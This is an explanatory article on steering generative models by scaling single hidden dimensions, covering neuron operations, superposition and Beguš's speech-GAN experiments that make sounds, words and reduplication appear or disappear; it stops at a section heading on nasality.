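# Steering generative models by scaling single hidden dimensions, and how reliable the control is

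## What does it mean to control a model by scaling one hidden dimension?

Activation steering means changing a model's internal values while it runs in order to change its output. The weights, which are set during training, stay the same. The narrowest form of steering changes one hidden dimension, which is a single coordinate of a vector inside the model. An experimenter increases its value, decreases it or holds it constant. In a network trained on recorded speech, this can make the sound [s] appear or disappear, and in a language model it can change the language or tone of the text.

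Scaling one hidden dimension is appealing partly for practical reasons, since it requires no retraining, and partly for scientific ones. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) argue in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* that successful intervention on a model is a prerequisite for interpreting how it works. In their view, a component counts as influential for a task only if changing it changes how the model does the task.

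### Activations, neurons and latent variables

A neural network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and then usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result. A coordinate's value for a particular input is called its activation. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and each coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron's activation is therefore exactly zero for some inputs, often most of them, and positive for the rest.

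Generative models, which produce new data such as sound or text, differ in how they turn input into output. A generative adversarial network (GAN) does it in one pass. During training, one network, the generator, turns a vector of random numbers, called latent variables, into an artificial example. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell artificial examples from real ones, while the generator learns to make examples that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, only the generator is needed to produce new examples. Donahue, McAuley and Puckette (2018) applied this method to raw sound in *Adversarial Audio Synthesis*. Their model, WaveGAN, turns one random vector into 16,384 audio samples in parallel, which is slightly more than a second of sound.

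A sequence model produces one step at a time. A language model takes the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it and runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole string is thus a product in which each token depends on all the tokens before it:

p(t₁, t₂, t₃, …) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) · …

Some speech models work in the same way, with audio samples or with tokens that stand for short stretches of sound. Donahue and colleagues cite the slowness of this loop as a drawback. The loop also matters for control, because an intervention changes the output, which then becomes part of the next input. In a GAN, by contrast, a change to the latent vector acts once, on the whole clip.

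A second difference is that a GAN's latent variable is an input, whereas a neuron's activation is computed from the input. The experimenter normally draws each latent variable at random, independently of the others, but can also choose it by hand. If the chosen value lies inside the range used in training, the generator receives an ordinary input. Setting a neuron overwrites a number the network has already computed, while thousands of other activations still reflect the original input. The network might never produce that combination on its own. Setting a ReLU neuron to zero also turns it off, whereas setting a latent variable to zero puts it in the middle of its range, if that range is centred on zero.

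### Four operations on one number

If a dimension's current value is a, an experimenter can multiply it by a factor α, clamp it to a fixed value c, shift it by a constant c, or ablate it, removing its contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. For example, a ReLU neuron might have activations of 0, 0.5 and 2 on three tokens, with an average of 0.83.

| Operation | Formula | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 2 |
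|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by α = 4 | a becomes αa | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Clamp to c = 4 | a becomes c | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shift by c = 4 | a becomes a + c | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Ablate to zero | a becomes 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate to the mean | a becomes its average | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Multiplication cannot activate a silent neuron, because α · 0 = 0, but clamping and shifting can. Multiplication exaggerates the existing pattern of activations across tokens, while a shift raises every activation and keeps the differences between tokens. A clamp removes the pattern, so the neuron no longer carries any information about the input. Mean ablation also removes the pattern, but it holds the neuron at a lower value, which slightly activates it on any token where it had been silent. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) still consider the mean a little more principled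 than zero, because zero has no special meaning for activations in general. For a ReLU neuron, zero means the neuron is inactive, so the choice is less clear.

Papers use these terms differently. "Scaling" strictly means multiplication, but many people use it for any amplification or suppression. *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026) tests versions of all four operations on language models that produce speech. Its multiplier is 1 + α, so a strength of 1 doubles the activation. Its clamp is a floor, max(a, α), which leaves higher values unchanged. A floor of 1 would turn the activations 0, 0.5 and 2 into 1, 1 and 2. The models use a smoother function than ReLU, such as SiLU, which lets small negative values through. An inactive neuron in such a model often has a value slightly below zero, and multiplying it by more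 than 1 makes it more negative.

All of these operations require choosing how large to make α or c. This size is the dose, and too high a dose makes the output repetitive or nonsensical.

### What one neuron adds to the rest of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel, because every layer reads from it and adds its output back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

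The neurons of a transformer lie in its feed-forward blocks, also called MLP blocks. Each has a set of incoming weights, which determine when it is active, and an output column v, a fixed vector as long as the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, accordingly define a neuron as this pair of weights and treat the activation as the value that links them. A block with n neurons changes the stream x at one token position as follows:

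x becomes x + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

One neuron's whole effect on the rest of the model is therefore its term a·v. The activation a sets the term's length and sign, while the direction v stays fixed. Multiplying the activation by α replaces a·v with αa·v, which adds (α − 1)a·v. With α = 4 and the three activations from the table, the additions are 0, 1.5v and 6v. The same factor thus has a different effect at each token, and the effect is largest where the neuron was already most active. A shift adds the same c·v at every token. A clamp adds (c − a)·v, which for c = 4 gives 4v, 3.5v and 2v, so the addition is largest where the neuron was inactive.

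Gated feed-forward blocks, common in newer models, multiply each activation by a second value u, computed in parallel, before multiplying by the output column v. Zhao and colleagues intervene before the multiplication by u, so adding a constant c to the activation adds c·u·v to the block's output. This addition varies between tokens because u does, and it reverses direction wherever u is negative.

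Adding a multiple of v can bring out a particular word or language because it changes the scores the model gives to tokens. At the end of the computation, the model compares the stream with one stored vector per token to get a score for each, then turns the scores into probabilities using exponentials. If a change raises one token's score by 2 and leaves a rival's alone, the odds between them shift by a factor of e², about 7.4. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) examined these additions by the tokens they favour, and found that the vectors of single neurons often promote concepts that people can recognise. The effect on the scores is seldom so direct, because later layers also take the changed stream as input and their outputs change too.

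High activity alone is a poor guide to a neuron's influence. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures a neuron's share of a block's total update m by projecting the neuron's term a·v onto m, which gives ⟨a·v, m⟩ / ‖m‖². A neuron can fire often during a behaviour and still have a share near zero, or a negative share if its term points against the update.

Changing one dimension moves a layer's vector along a single coordinate axis, whereas adding a steering vector changes many dimensions at once. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes a steering vector by running the model on two contrasting prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it to that layer's input. Shifting a single feed-forward neuron has a similar effect, because it adds a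 multiple of the neuron's output weight vector to the residual stream, and that vector generally has many nonzero coordinates. However, the experimenter can't freely choose the vector's direction. Stoehr and colleagues tried something in between and multiplied whole activation vectors by learned factors, which preserves each vector's direction. For a 19-token prompt in the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL, with one intervention per layer and token, this takes 912 numbers, compared with 1,459,200 for freely chosen steering vectors.

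### Producing a behaviour and stopping it

A neuron works as an on/off switch for a behaviour only if it is both sufficient and necessary for that behaviour, and neither property implies the other. If amplifying a neuron makes a language model write French, the neuron is sufficient, at least for the prompts and scaling factor that the experimenter tried. If ablating it stops the model from writing French when a user asks for it, the neuron is necessary.

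Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits, in which components A and B feed a third component, C, to show why amplifying and ablating a component can give different results. In the first, C responds only when A and B are both active. Removing A stops the response, but restoring A while B is inactive does not bring it back, so an experimenter who only amplifies would miss A. In the second, either A or B is enough for C to respond. Activating A produces the response, but removing it changes nothing as long as B still works, so an experimenter who only ablates would miss A. Both arrangements occur in real transformers, where some components depend on others and some back each other up.

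Their experiments on sufficiency use activation patching rather than amplification. Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, so the copied value is one that the model itself produced. Multiplying an activation by ten can create a value that no ordinary input would. If the model then produces French, this shows that the neuron can drive the behaviour, but not that it normally does.

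Tests of necessity have a weakness too, because the result may depend on what the experimenter substitutes for the activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares mean and zero ablation on sets of neurons that matter for particular tasks. The sets selected by one method scored 0.49 for necessity under both mean and zero ablation, and those selected by another method scored 0.45 and 0.50. The choice of ablation made little difference overall, but in two Llama models the second method's sets dropped from 0.49 and 0.48 under zero ablation to 0.36 and 0.39 under mean ablation. These figures are for groups of neurons, and a single neuron could well be more sensitive to the choice.

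Even a clean result in both directions supports only a limited claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal, when a chat model declines harmful requests. If activations merely correlate with refusal, an observer can only use them to predict it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening at that point affects refusal under the test conditions. This doesn't show that the experimenter has found the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompts. Reliable control requires the effect to carry over, which most demonstrations don't establish.

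### Several features in the same dimensions

Unlike the neurons described so far, a neuron often responds to several unrelated features, in which case it is called polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that some neurons do match a single recognisable feature of the input, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025), polysemanticity is why it is hard to isolate the part of a model that handles one language by looking for individual neurons.

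The proposed explanation is superposition: a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so one dimension takes part in several features. In the smallest case, two features share a single dimension, with positive values indicating one feature and negative values the other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate how reliable this encoding is. The readout fails only when both features occur together and cancel, which happens on one input in 10,000 if each occurs independently on 1% of inputs. Rare features can therefore share a dimension with few errors. But multiplying this dimension by 4 amplifies whichever of the two features is present.

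The difficulty is easier to see with three features in two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours as the features. Red is the vector (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), all at 120° to one another. Reading a colour back means taking the dot product of the stored vector with that colour's vector and replacing negative results with zero. Pure green gives 1 for green and −0.5 for both red and blue. The negative values become zero, so the readout is exact.

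Red lies entirely along the first dimension, but changing that dimension also affects green and blue. Clamping it to 1 while the network stores pure green raises red to 1 in the readout, cuts green from 1 to 0.25, and leaves blue at 0. Clamping it to −1 when nothing is stored produces green and blue at 0.5 each. Multiplying it by 3 raises pure red to 3, but also raises pure green and pure blue to 1.5 each. Ablating it removes red completely and weakens green and blue by a quarter. An experimenter who tested only red inputs would report that the dimension switches red on and off perfectly. No setting of either dimension alone adds green without disturbing another colour on some input.

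The scheme also fails when too many features are present at once. Equal amounts of red, green and blue add up to (0, 0), which is also what the network stores for no colour. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red of strength 1/3 has the same vector as a salmon with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3. If at most two colours can occur together, each vector has only one meaning.

In larger spaces the crowding can be much milder. For unit vectors, the largest overlap between any two of d feature directions in m dimensions is at least √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))), which is 0.5 for the three colours but only about 0.03 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. Even when features overlap little, though, a single coordinate can still mix several of them. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features that each lie on the axis of a different neuron. Rotating both features by 45° makes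 each neuron respond to both, even though the features remain at right angles, so there is no superposition and the network has lost no information. Scaling either neuron now changes both features, while a steering vector along one of the diagonals would change only one.

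## How was a speech GAN made to produce or drop a single sound?

Early interventions on GANs changed units that shared a feature as a group. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator on pictures of bedrooms and tried to stop it from drawing windows. Each unit in such a generator is a feature map, a grid of activations that covers the whole picture. The researchers drew 52 boxes around windows in a sample of 150 generated images and fitted a regression that used the activations in a late layer to predict which spots lay on a window. They then removed all 200 feature maps with positive weights in that regression and generated new bedrooms, in which other objects had replaced most of the windows.

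*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used smaller groups of 20 units out of 512, and inserted objects as well as deleting them. Setting one group to zero erased most of the people from generated conference rooms. Zeroing other groups removed most curtains and windows but only shrank tables and chairs. Holding 20 "door" units at a fixed value added doors to buildings but not to the sky or trees. The choice of units mattered, since ablating 20 units that caused visual flaws improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17.

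*Generative Adversarial Phonology* (Beguš, 2020) applied the same sequence of labelling, regression and intervention to speech. Beguš changed individual latent variables at the generator's input, often setting them to values far outside the range used in training. He wanted to model how children learn the sound patterns of a language, and he controlled the output to find out what the network had learned.

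### "Pit", "spit" and the training data

To make the sounds [p], [t] and [k], called stops, a speaker blocks the airflow completely and then releases it. At the start of an English word such as "pit", a puff of air called aspiration follows the release. After [s], as in "spit", the puff is missing. On a recording, the difference appears in the time between the release and when the vocal folds start vibrating for the vowel. In Beguš's training data, this time averaged 50 milliseconds for [p] at the start of a word and 19 milliseconds for [p] after [s].

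Beguš cut 5,463 word beginnings from TIMIT, a speech corpus with ten sentences from each of 630 American speakers. Of these, 4,930 contain a stop and a vowel, and the other 533 (9.8%) have an [s] before the stop. The network, WaveGAN, was trained on the audio alone, without transcriptions or marked boundaries between speech sounds. It had 100 latent variables, each between −1 and 1 during training.

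The sound [s] is a convenient target because its distinct hiss shows up clearly in a spectrogram, which shows the energy at each frequency over time. A generator that adds [s] should also shorten the aspiration of the stop that follows, even though a moment of closure separates the two.

Beguš analysed the network after 12,255 training steps. This was the first of five versions with output clear enough for acoustic measurements. Donahue and colleagues had trained WaveGAN models for 200,000 steps. Stopping early made the comparison with children more informative, but Beguš suspects that the network's encoding of [s] was still unsettled.

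### From 3,800 clips to seven variables

To find the variables behind [s], Beguš first inspected the spectrograms of 3,800 clips generated from random latent vectors and labelled whether each clip contained an [s]. Of these, 271 (7.13%) did, somewhat below the share in the training data. Clips with an [s] counted even if the stop or the vowel was missing, but the hissing aspiration that [t] can have before some vowels did not count as an [s]. Beguš did all the labelling alone and acknowledges in a preprint of the paper that a few labels may be wrong.

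The next step was a logistic regression, which relates the probability p of an [s] to the values of all 100 latent variables:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β₁₀₀z₁₀₀

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of an [s]. If a variable has a coefficient β of 1, raising it by 1 multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. A negative coefficient means that low values of the variable favour [s], as with z11. Beguš also fitted models that replace each straight-line term with a flexible curve, in case [s] was most likely at middle values of some variable. The curves were nearly straight, and two other statistical methods gave similar results.

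This regression gives better evidence of causation than the one on bedroom images, because latent variables vary independently of one another. If one of them reliably correlates with [s], it must contribute to [s], for the same reason that a randomised trial can show that a drug works. Activations in a late layer all depend on the same earlier layers, so a feature map can correlate with windows without helping to produce them. The speech regression is imprecise, however, because it has only 271 positive clips for 100 coefficients, fewer than three each, and Beguš treats the result as a list of candidates to test.

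The seven variables most strongly associated with [s] are, in descending order, z5, z11, z49, z29, z74, z26 and z14. The strength of association drops clearly after these seven, but Beguš calls the cutoff "somewhat arbitrary" because it then declines gradually across the remaining variables, some of which probably affect [s] too.

Labelling thousands of clips by hand is slow. Šegedin and Beguš (2025), in *Exploring the encoding of linguistic representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, later proposed a supplementary method that needs no labels. Each latent variable has its own set of 16,384 weights in the generator's first layer, and their average size roughly indicates how strongly the variable affects the output, but not which property of the sound it affects.

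### Forcing [s] into the output

Beguš then set the chosen variables by hand, left the others random, and counted the clips that contained an [s].

| Latent variables | Clips with [s] |
|---|---|
| All 100 random | 271 of 3,800 (7%) |
| Seven variables at 1 or −1, the rest random | 73 of 100 |
| z11 at −15, the rest random | 87 of 100 |
| z11 at −25, the rest random | 96 of 100 |

In the seven-variable test, each variable was set to the end of its training range that favours [s], which raised the odds of an [s] about 35-fold. If the seven contributed equally, each would multiply the odds by about 1.7, and one alone would raise the share of clips with [s] from 7% to only about 11%. Every value was within the training range, but the combination was very unusual. The chance that seven random values all land within 0.1 of the chosen ends is less than one in a billion.

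A single variable can match the group only if its value is extreme. At −25, z11 contributes 25 times as much to the first layer as it ever could in training. The vector of the other 99 variables typically has a length of about 5.7, less than a quarter of z11's magnitude. Even so, four of the 100 clips had no [s]. Given the sample size, the true success rate at −25 could be anywhere from about 90% to 98%.

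Setting any variable to an extreme value might make clips noisier. In a larger test of this possibility, Beguš took the 25 variables with the largest regression coefficients and six lower-ranked ones, set each in turn to 4.5 or −4.5, and generated 100 clips per variable. The other 99 variables had the same random values in every set of 100, so differences between sets came from the variable under test. In the 3,100 labelled clips, variables with larger coefficients produced [s] more often (p < 0.0001). For low-ranked variables such as z90, z9, z4 and z7, the share of clips with [s] stayed close to the original 7%.

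The low-ranked variables, set to the same value, thus serve as a control, much like the random units that Bau and colleagues ablated. They show that a value of 4.5 doesn't produce [s] just by being out of range. However, Beguš reports results at much larger magnitudes only for z11, so the experiment doesn't rule out that another variable would also produce hissing clips at −25.

### How the sound fades

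The [s] in the generated clips changes by degrees, which counting it as present or absent doesn't capture. To measure this change, Beguš moved each of the seven variables from −4.5 to 4.5 in steps of 0.5 while the other 99 kept their random values, producing a series of 19 clips for each variable. The analysis covers 29 random starting vectors for which at least one of the seven series contained an [s].

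Seven series for each of 29 vectors would make 203 series, but Beguš measured only 161, presumably because [s] never appeared in the other 42. If so, about one series in five had no [s] at any setting from −4.5 to 4.5, even though changing another variable could produce it from the same starting vector.

In the measured series, the hiss generally weakened as the variable moved away from the end that favours [s], and eventually disappeared. The aspiration of a stop then appeared in its place, so a clip like the start of "spit" became one like the start of "pit". Sometimes the hiss gradually turned into aspiration. To check whether the whole clip was getting quieter, Beguš compared the peak loudness of the hiss with that of the vowel. The hiss faded relative to the vowel for six of the seven variables, but the change was not statistically significant for the seventh, z74.

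In the other direction, the effect on the loudness of [s] levelled off at about 3.5 or −3.5, which is why Beguš chose 4.5 as the standard dose. For z11, however, the share of clips with [s] was still rising between −15 and −25. A dose that brings [s] close to full loudness in the clips that have it can therefore be too low to produce [s] in every clip.

The seven variables also affect how the [s] sounds. Beguš divided each [s] into ten slices and measured how the energy in each slice was distributed across frequencies. The variables produced similar noise just before [s] disappeared, but they differed at extreme values. The average frequency followed a different course under z11 than under most of the others, and z74 stood out mainly in how lopsided the spectrum was. Setting z11 to an extreme value therefore produces a particular kind of [s], and an experimenter who wants a different kind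 has to change other variables as well.

### Is z11 a switch for [s]?

Setting z11 to −25 almost always produces [s], but [s] can also occur without z11's contribution. At least six other variables also make [s] more likely, and their contributions add up in the regression, so together they can outweigh a value of z11 that works against [s]. Setting z11 to zero removes only its own contribution.

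There is also less evidence for turning [s] off than for turning it on. Beguš shows [s] disappearing in the series of 19 clips, but doesn't report how often z11 removes [s] from a random sample of clips that have one. Such a test would have to start from clips with [s], because only about seven in 100 random clips contain one.

The value of z11 at which [s] disappears differs from clip to clip and probably depends on the other 99 variables. Beguš suggests that [s] may start out louder in some contexts and therefore take a larger change to remove. Bau and colleagues found a similar dependence on context when the same 20 units produced a door on a building but nothing in the sky. An experimenter could set z11 beyond every value at which [s] was observed to disappear, but this would change most clips more than necessary.

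The regression ranked two other variables, z41 and z98, much lower, although both produced many clips with [s] at their extreme values. As an experimenter moves either one back towards zero, the [s] stops inside the training range. The regression used only clips from that range, so it can miss variables like these. Beguš left them out of the later analysis because their [s] might be a side effect of some other property. The count of seven variables that can produce [s] is therefore a minimum. The two cases also show that an effect at an extreme value is weak evidence about what a variable does in ordinary clips. The evidence for z11 is stronger because the regression had already linked it to [s] inside the training range.

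The variable z14 produced its most [s]-like result at around 2.5. At the extreme value, its clips contained a noise somewhere between [s] and aspiration, which made them hard to label. An experimenter who used 4.5 for every variable would therefore underestimate z14's effect on [s].

Setting z11 to −25 produces an [s] almost every time, more reliably than any other setting, but the result is the least natural. In every clip that contained an [s], the hiss reached the maximum amplitude that the audio format allows, so the experimenter can no longer control how loud it is. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) found a related trade-off in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, which developed the use of extreme values into a formal method and applied it to the clicks of sperm whales. The effects of different inputs overlapped inside the training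 range and became easier to tell apart outside it, but the sound grew noisier as the values became more extreme.

A correct "spit" also needs an unaspirated [p], and the generator had only partly learned this rule. Among 2,000 ordinary clips, Beguš found 156 with [s], a stop and a vowel. The delay before the vowel was shorter in these than in clips without [s], as it should be. But in 19 of them (12.2%), it was longer than in any training clip with [s], and in one it reached 109 milliseconds, compared with a training maximum of about 65. The 19 don't include clips with a delay of, say, 60 milliseconds, which would already be unusually long after [s]. Beguš measured these delays in ordinary clips, so the error rate when z11 forces an [s] could be higher or lower. A clip that counts as a success in the z11 tests contains an [s], but the rest of the word may still be wrong.

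All of these results come from one trained network. Nothing in the training ties [s] to the eleventh latent variable, so anyone who retrained WaveGAN from a new random start would have to repeat the search, and might find more or fewer than seven variables.

### A prefix controlled by one variable

The same method gave a much cleaner result in another network. In *Local and non-local dependency learning and emergence of rule-like representations*, Beguš (2020) trained WaveGAN on 270 recordings of invented words read by one speaker. Of these, 117 had a prefix, either a vowel alone or a vowel followed by [n] or [m]. Beguš labelled 500 generated clips, of which 211 (42%) had a prefix, and ran a regression on the latent variables. This time the drop came after a single variable, z16.

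With z16 at −4.5, all 100 generated clips had a prefix. With z16 at 4.5, only one in 100 did. These figures cover both directions, unlike those for z11, and the values were less than a third as far from zero as the −15 at which z11 produced [s] in 87 clips. Control was less reliable when z16 was closer to zero. When Beguš set it to −2.5 while varying a second variable, 635 of 780 clips (81%) had a prefix.

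Beguš argues that a network encodes a property more sharply when its training data vary less. Recordings of one speaker reading a list of short words are more uniform than recordings of 630 speakers reading sentences. But the prefix was also in 43% of the training recordings, whereas [s] was in fewer than 10%, and the network with the prefix trained for 20,990 steps instead of 12,255. Either difference could also have made the encoding sharper, and Beguš did not test them separately.

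## Does one variable stand for one linguistic property in speech GANs?

One latent variable controlled the prefix in the invented words almost completely, whereas Beguš found at least seven that could produce [s] in the English word beginnings. In a strict one-to-one match, no other variable would affect the property, and the variable would affect nothing else. The [s] network does not meet this standard, although Beguš and Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, call its mapping "almost one-to-one". The case for one-to-one control is stronger in networks whose training rewards it.

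### Training a generator to make its code audible

WaveGAN's generator only has to produce convincing clips, so a property can end up spread over any number of latent variables. Beguš (2020), in *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*, gave some of the variables a job of their own. A few of the 100 latent variables form a code, and the rest are random as before. A third network, the Q-network, receives only the generated clip and estimates which code went into it. The training objective is:

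min over G and Q, max over D: E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z, c))] − λ · L(G, Q)

Here x is a real recording, z the random variables and c the code. G is the generator, and D is the discriminator's score for how real a clip sounds. L measures how much information the clip carries about the code, and λ sets its weight. In practice, L depends on the average log probability that the Q-network assigns to the correct code. With five equally likely codes, guessing uniformly gives log(1/5), about −1.61, and identifying the code with certainty gives 0. The Q-network's errors are also used to update the generator's weights, which pushes the generator to make clips that differ audibly from one code to the next.

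The objective doesn't require the code to represent words, so the generator could in principle use it for any other audible property. Beguš argues that other properties would be harder for the Q-network to recover. His set-up also favours words, because he cut them out of the recordings in advance and, in most experiments, provided as many codes as there were words.

ciwGAN's code is a one-hot vector, in which one variable is 1 and the others are 0, so five words need five variables and each word can have its own. fiwGAN's code is binary, and each variable can be 0 or 1 independently of the others. Three variables cover 2³ = 8 words, but each variable is 1 for four of them. fiwGAN therefore represents each word by a combination of values, and no single variable can stand for it.

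### Five words and five codes

In the simplest test, Beguš trained ciwGAN on 3,205 clips of the words "oily", "rag", "suit", "water" and "year" from the TIMIT corpus. He then set one code variable at a time to 2, twice its training value, and generated 100 clips per code. The 95 random variables took the same values in every set of 100, as in the [s] experiment. He repeated the test after further training. A phonetician who did not know the details of the experiment transcribed all 1,000 generated clips.

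| Code variable set to 2 | Assigned word | Correct after 8,011 steps | Correct after 19,244 steps | Main confusion, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | suit | 72% | 74% | year (21%, 9%) |
| c2 | year | 70% | 71% | suit (12%, 16%) |
| c3 | water | 84% | 78% | oily (10%, 12%) |
| c4 | oily | 26% | 37% | water (61%, 48%) |
| c5 | rag | 98% | 92% | almost none |

The average success rate hardly changed with training, rising from 70% to 70.4%. "Oily" improved, while "water" and "rag" each fell by six points. Assigning "oily" to c4 is also generous, since this code produced "water" more often than "oily" at both stages. Beguš chose "oily" because no other code produced the word as often, and he takes the later improvement as support.

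The generator sometimes produced "suit" in place of "year" and vice versa, and did the same with "water" and "oily", but it almost never swapped words between the two pairs. Some clips blended two words. The code for "water" produced about 15 clips of "watery", a word absent from the training data, and these count as successes in the table. The codes for "suit" and "year" both produced "sear", probably because four recordings of "year" begin with a sound like "sh".

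With ten words and ten codes, nine words had success rates between 39% and 99%. The tenth, "rag", had no code of its own. The best code for it produced "rag" about 20% of the time and "dark" more than twice as often.

### What higher code values do

Beguš tested much higher values in a fiwGAN trained on eight words. With the active variables at 2, six of the words had success rates between 46% and 61%. With all three variables at 5, 93 of 100 clips were "dark", and at 15 all of them were. The code for "ask" produced that word in 97 clips at 5 and in all 100 at 15. At 15, the codes for "carry" and "water" also produced their words every time, and the code for "greasy" did so 93 times. The code for "suit" produced an [s], a vowel and a [t] in 87 clips, but the vowel was not the one in "suit".

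Higher values cannot help every word. One of the eight codes is (0, 0, 0), which scaling leaves unchanged, and no word was clearly associated with it. "Like" and "year" apparently shared the code (0, 1, 1), which produced both words at 5 and a blend that was hard to identify at 15. The successful codes also lost variety at 15, where the clips for each code were almost identical even though the other 97 variables still varied at random.

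One fiwGAN variable, φ1, seemed to represent the sound [s] as well as help select words. It was set to 1 in the codes for "ask", "greasy" and "suit", which all contain [s], and in the code for "dark", whose final [k] has an [s]-like release in about 27% of the recordings Beguš checked. He calculates an 8.6% probability that four such words would share a value by chance. The code for "dark" also produced a few clips of "start", although the training data contained no [st] sequence. But φ1 alone does not determine whether a clip contains [s]. Two of the codes with φ1 set to 0 produced [s]-like noise in 43 and 41 of 100 clips, more than the 35 from the code for "dark".

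The match between codes and words was looser in a fiwGAN trained on all 6,229 different words in TIMIT, with 13 code variables, which give 8,192 possible codes. Beguš listened to the output of 70 codes and found one clearly recognisable word for 29 of them. Six words appeared under more than one code, and "is" appeared under three. A combination of four variables controlled initial [k]. The sound appeared reliably in the six tested codes that had three of these variables on and the fourth off, but not in the other 64.

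### Copying a syllable

A code can also stand for a process, such as reduplication. Speakers of many languages repeat part of a word to change its meaning, as when "pala" becomes "papala". The added syllable depends on the word, so a network that has learned only a fixed prefix cannot reduplicate correctly. Beguš (2020), in *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks*, trained ciwGAN with two code variables on 996 recordings of one speaker saying plain and reduplicated words. The training data never paired a plain word with its reduplicated form.

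| Code (c1, c2) | Clips with a copied syllable |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 22 of 100 |
| (0, 1) | 60 of 100 |
| (5, 0) | 2 of 100 |
| (0, 5) | 87 of 100 |

At the training values, the code only made copying more or less likely. At 5 it came close to determining the result.

To find out whether the code changed anything else, Beguš generated 100 series of 25 clips. In each series, the code moved gradually from (1.5, 0) to (0, 1.5) while the other 98 variables stayed fixed. The output never switched between plain and reduplicated in 55 of the series. It did in the other 45, and in about 25 of those, a little over half, the copied syllable was the only major difference. In the remaining 20 or so, other sounds changed as well, so that a word like "nari" became "nanuri".

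A harder test combined two controls. The training data included words beginning with [s], but never in reduplicated form. Beguš used regression to find a random variable, z90, that favoured [s], then set it to 7 and the code to (0, 7.25). The network produced a reduplicated word with [s], such as "sesiru", in 33 of 100 clips. The other 67 had a copied syllable with a different consonant, or an [s] without copying. No clip had a copied syllable whose consonant clearly differed from that of the word.

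Beguš repeated the experiment with two pairs of variables in plain WaveGAN, which has no Q-network. One pair gave reduplicated [s] words in one clip out of 100, and the other in four. The gap with ciwGAN suggests that the Q-network makes properties easier to combine, though the comparison rests on one trained network of each kind. Even in ciwGAN, z90 controlled more than [s], since all the reduplicated words it produced had the vowel [i] after the [s]. To get [s] with the vowel [a], Beguš had to use another variable, z4.

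A code may also represent something other than the property of interest. In *Unsupervised Learning and Representation of Mandarin Tonal Categories by a Generative CNN*, Schenck and Beguš (2025) trained three ciwGAN models on Mandarin, in which the pitch contour of a syllable distinguishes words. Pitch differed between codes in all three models, but only the one trained solely on male voices encoded tone consistently. In work on Thai, Vietnamese and Cantonese, Kat found that changing ciwGAN's codes turned short vowels into long ones and also introduced interactions between vowel and tone.

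### How one variable's effect spreads through the layers

Beguš and Zhou traced the effect of z11, the variable that most reliably produced [s] in the earlier WaveGAN, through the four intermediate layers between the input and the sound. Each layer holds many feature maps, which are sequences of activations along the clip's time axis. The first layer has 512 maps of 64 steps, and the fourth has 64 maps of 4,096 steps. They moved z11 from 5 to −15 with the other 99 variables fixed, and averaged all the maps in each layer into one curve.

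In the first layer, four values on the curve grew as z11 fell, and little else changed. Each step in this layer corresponds to 16 milliseconds of sound, which is far too coarse to represent the hiss of [s] directly, so the layer can indicate only roughly where the [s] goes and how strong it is. In the second layer, the four values became a more detailed pattern, and in the third, the [s] began to look different from the vowel. The fourth layer had separate stretches of noise, silence and regular vibration that lined up with the [s], the stop and the vowel in the finished clip.

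This orderly pattern depends on the averaging. Beguš and Zhou describe individual feature maps as "highly sporadic", and the same map may encode different properties in two similar clips. They also sorted the fourth layer's maps into two groups by their average activity over 1,000 clips, half with z11 at −15 and half at 15. One group was active almost only during [s], while the other was active during [s] and the rest of the syllable. So an input variable can clearly affect one sound even though many of the units that produce the effect are also active during other sounds. The pattern was less clear for reduplication, even in the first layer, where raising its code produced a few spikes for the two vowels, but they stood out less sharply than those for [s].

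### Nasality in English and French

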